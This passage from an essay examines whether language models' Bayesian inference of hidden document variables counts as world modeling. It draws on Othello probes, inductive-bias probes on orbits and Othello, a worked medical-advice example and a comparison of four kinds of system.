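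The objection is also weaker for inferences about authors than for inferences about the events they describe. A physician's post is a product of her expertise rather than a report about it, and can reveal her training even if she never mentions it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the activation of Radford's sentiment neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. The neuron also meets their causal condition, since fixing its value steered the generated reviews.

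Some inferences about a document fail their other conditions. In the earlier example of sports and financial reports, one can identify the more likely source from the input, by checking whether "goal" has occurred more often than "market", or from the output, by checking which of the two words the network gives the higher probability. Both checks are simple functions, so this inference is neither learned nor emergent in their sense, although it is exactly Bayesian.

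The fourth premise is the least secure. Yildirim and Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which includes inferring the task in a text and predicting the next word accordingly. This is close to the inference that Xie and colleagues describe. "Worldly knowledge" also requires using a world model. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered incorrectly eight times. They suggest that the model may have inferred that its task was to compare two phrases, then relied on how plausible each phrase was as text. Their test shows how a model can have instrumental knowledge without worldly knowledge, but results from a 2023 model are poor evidence about current ones.

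A defender can answer that θ can be more than a label. If a document describes several routes through an invented town, the town's layout is fixed within the document and varies between documents, so it is a document variable as well as a map. Networks can also learn structured representations from prediction alone. Yildirim and Paul discuss a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe could recover the whole board from the model's activations, and changing the encoded board changed the predicted moves appropriately. But the training set had more than a million examples from a small domain, and Yildirim and Paul expect models of ordinary text to acquire mostly partial worldly knowledge. The fourth premise therefore does not follow from the other three, and whether it holds depends on which θ a model infers.

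### Two readings of θ

On the predictive reading, θ is a way to summarize what we can observe. De Finetti's theorem gives us such a θ for exchangeable data, but it does not identify θ with anything in the world. On the realist reading, θ refers to something that helped produce the text, such as the physician's training.

Two causal explanations can give exactly the same predictions. Suppose half the people who post medical advice are physicians. Physicians use the technical term "myocardial infarction" 80% of the time and give correct advice 90% of the time. The other posters use the term 10% of the time and give correct advice 50% of the time. If expertise is the only link between using the term and giving correct advice, the advice is correct in 86% of the posts that contain the term and in 57% of those that don't.

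Suppose instead that expertise plays no part, but 45% of writers happen to know the term, and searching for it leads them to better websites. These writers give correct advice 86% of the time, and everyone else 57%. Both stories assign the same probability to every combination of wording and advice, so no amount of success in predicting such posts can favor one over the other.

An intervention would distinguish the two stories. If a website taught every writer the term before they posted, the share of correct advice would stay at 70% in the first story and rise to 86% in the second. A language model could learn this difference from texts that describe such an experiment. The model is therefore limited by which texts it has read, rather than by text itself.

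An exact posterior does not determine how a system uses it. Wu constructs two systems with the same posterior over a hidden θ, which is either 0 or 1, and both report the same probabilities when asked. Each is then given a new input of 0 or 1, which it should copy if θ is 0 and reverse if θ is 1. One system uses its posterior to decide. The other always copies, so it fails whenever θ is 1, even though its posterior is exact. Bayes' rule also only redistributes probability among hypotheses that a learner already has. In the theory of document variables, pretraining has to supply those hypotheses, and a correct update in context cannot show what they refer to.

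Testing a learner on new cases can help show what it relies on. In another of Wu's examples, a capsule's color and active ingredient have always gone together, so a learner could be using either to predict recovery. Its prediction for a familiar ingredient in a new color would reveal which. In the medical example, one could give a model posts that physicians wrote in plain language for their patients. The model should still expect correct advice if it had inferred expertise, but not if it relied on technical vocabulary.

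Zhang, Chen and Chen offer the best theoretical argument for the realist side. They accept that fit to the data cannot identify the true variables, but argue that a preference for simplicity can. Suppose a review has two hidden causes, the writer's expertise and attitude, each coded as +1 or −1. A network could encode these two variables, or it could encode attitude and the product of the two, which is +1 for pleased experts and displeased novices. Both encodings hold the same information, but the first is simpler for tasks that depend only on expertise, and the second for tasks that depend only on the product.

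They prove that if all possible tasks are equally common, neither encoding is simpler on average. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, the simplest overall solution recovers those variables, apart from their order and signs. This gives realists a reason to expect networks to learn more than a convenient summary of their data. However, the theorem assumes that the data determine the variables exactly, that the number of tasks is unlimited, that some tasks have one of the true variables as their answer, and that training finds the simplest solution. The theorem shows how a network could recover the causes of its data, but not whether language models have done so.

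### Inductive-bias probes

Kepler's ellipses predict the positions of planets very accurately, but Newton's laws also let us calculate what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. (A planet on a circular orbit would just escape.) Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether networks that predict sequences get as far as Newton. Their inductive-bias probe measures what a network readily learns from a little new data:

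1. Choose the states that the proposed world model would use, such as positions on an Othello board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small sample of labeled sequences.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences, then repeat with new labels many times.

A network that generalizes by state should *respect* state, giving the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same state. It should also *distinguish* states, often giving different predictions for sequences that lead to different ones. Vafa's team tested networks on Othello and on a simpler problem, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. The table shows the networks' scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random weights.

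| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After pretraining, the networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and legal about 90% of the time in Othello. Pretraining clearly helped the LSTM on the line. In Othello, it left the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and made it worse at distinguishing different ones. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to merge different boards that allow the same next moves. The Bayesian theory permits this because, if players choose among legal moves at random, predicting the next move requires only the set of legal moves.

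Their physics experiment includes a document variable, the masses, which stay fixed within each simulated solar system while the positions and velocities change. A transformer trained on 10 million such systems predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999, even for systems it had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were nonsensical, and three did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

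The comparison is not quite fair, because the comparison model was given the masses, whereas the transformer could barely infer the planets' masses from their orbits. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on that mass. The difference in inputs does not explain the missing distances, though, so it is still reasonable to conclude that the network relied on rules specific to each task.

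These results don't necessarily contradict Kenneth Li's team's finding that their Othello network represents the board, because a probe detects what a network encodes, while Vafa's test detects what it uses when it learns something new. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define world models by their internals because a lookup table could predict every state in tic-tac-toe without modeling the game. They also accept that the Othello network combines its representation of the board with brittle rules of thumb. Vafa's test is more relevant for someone who wants to adapt a network to new tasks, since networks that scored higher on it were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which color had more pieces.

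Changing the environment can expose the same weakness. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan but did far worse when researchers randomly blocked 1% of the streets. A model with a consistent internal map could have found detours.

### Four systems compared

The definitions give different verdicts on systems that all infer something hidden from text.

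| System | Encodes real causes | Shares their structure | Supports intervention | Tracks change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache model | no | no | no | only in recent word use |
| Topic classifier | if topics count as causes | no | no | no |
| Model that infers a writer's expertise | yes | very little | only with further evidence | no |
| Model that follows objects through a story | within the story | yes | for actions the story might describe | yes |

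The cache model shows most clearly that Bayesian inference is not enough for world modeling. Its inference can be exact, but it stores only word counts. These counts are a simple function of the input, so the cache has learned nothing by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

A topic classifier may encode a real cause of the text, since a writer usually chooses a subject before choosing words. But its developers trained it to output the topic, so the encoding is not emergent. A language model that infers the topic as a by-product of prediction is a better candidate for having a world model, provided the topic is harder to read from its output than in the sports example.

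A model that infers expertise has information about a real person, which satisfies the definition based on causes. In the closest experiment discussed so far, Chen, Wu and colleagues changed a chatbot's estimate of its user's education and its replies changed, so the estimate met the causal condition at least in part. Changing the estimate is different from intervening on the world, as the medical example showed. A counterfactual would require still more. To predict what this writer would have posted with medical training, the model would have to change her expertise while keeping her patient and her opinions the same. Researchers also disagree about whether such knowledge counts as a world model. Yildirim and Paul count representations of people's beliefs and desires as world models, whereas Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, treat agent models as a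 separate concept.

Andreas's *Language Models as World Models* illustrates the last system with a story from Eugene Charniak's PhD thesis. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent who owns what and update this if Janet buys the top anyway. It should also work out what would follow if she bought a kite instead. Such a model has structure, tracks change and supports at least some interventions. It fits the realist reading less neatly, because Jack's top existed only in the imagination of the story's author.

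This last model infers a changing hidden state, summarized by a belief state, rather than a document variable. Inference about a fixed θ cannot meet a definition of world modeling that requires tracking change. It can meet the definition based on causes if θ corresponds to something that really shaped the text, and the structural definition if θ is itself structured, like the layout of the invented town. To predict the results of actions, a model usually has to infer both the fixed variable and the changing state, as in the solar systems, where the fixed masses determine how the positions change.
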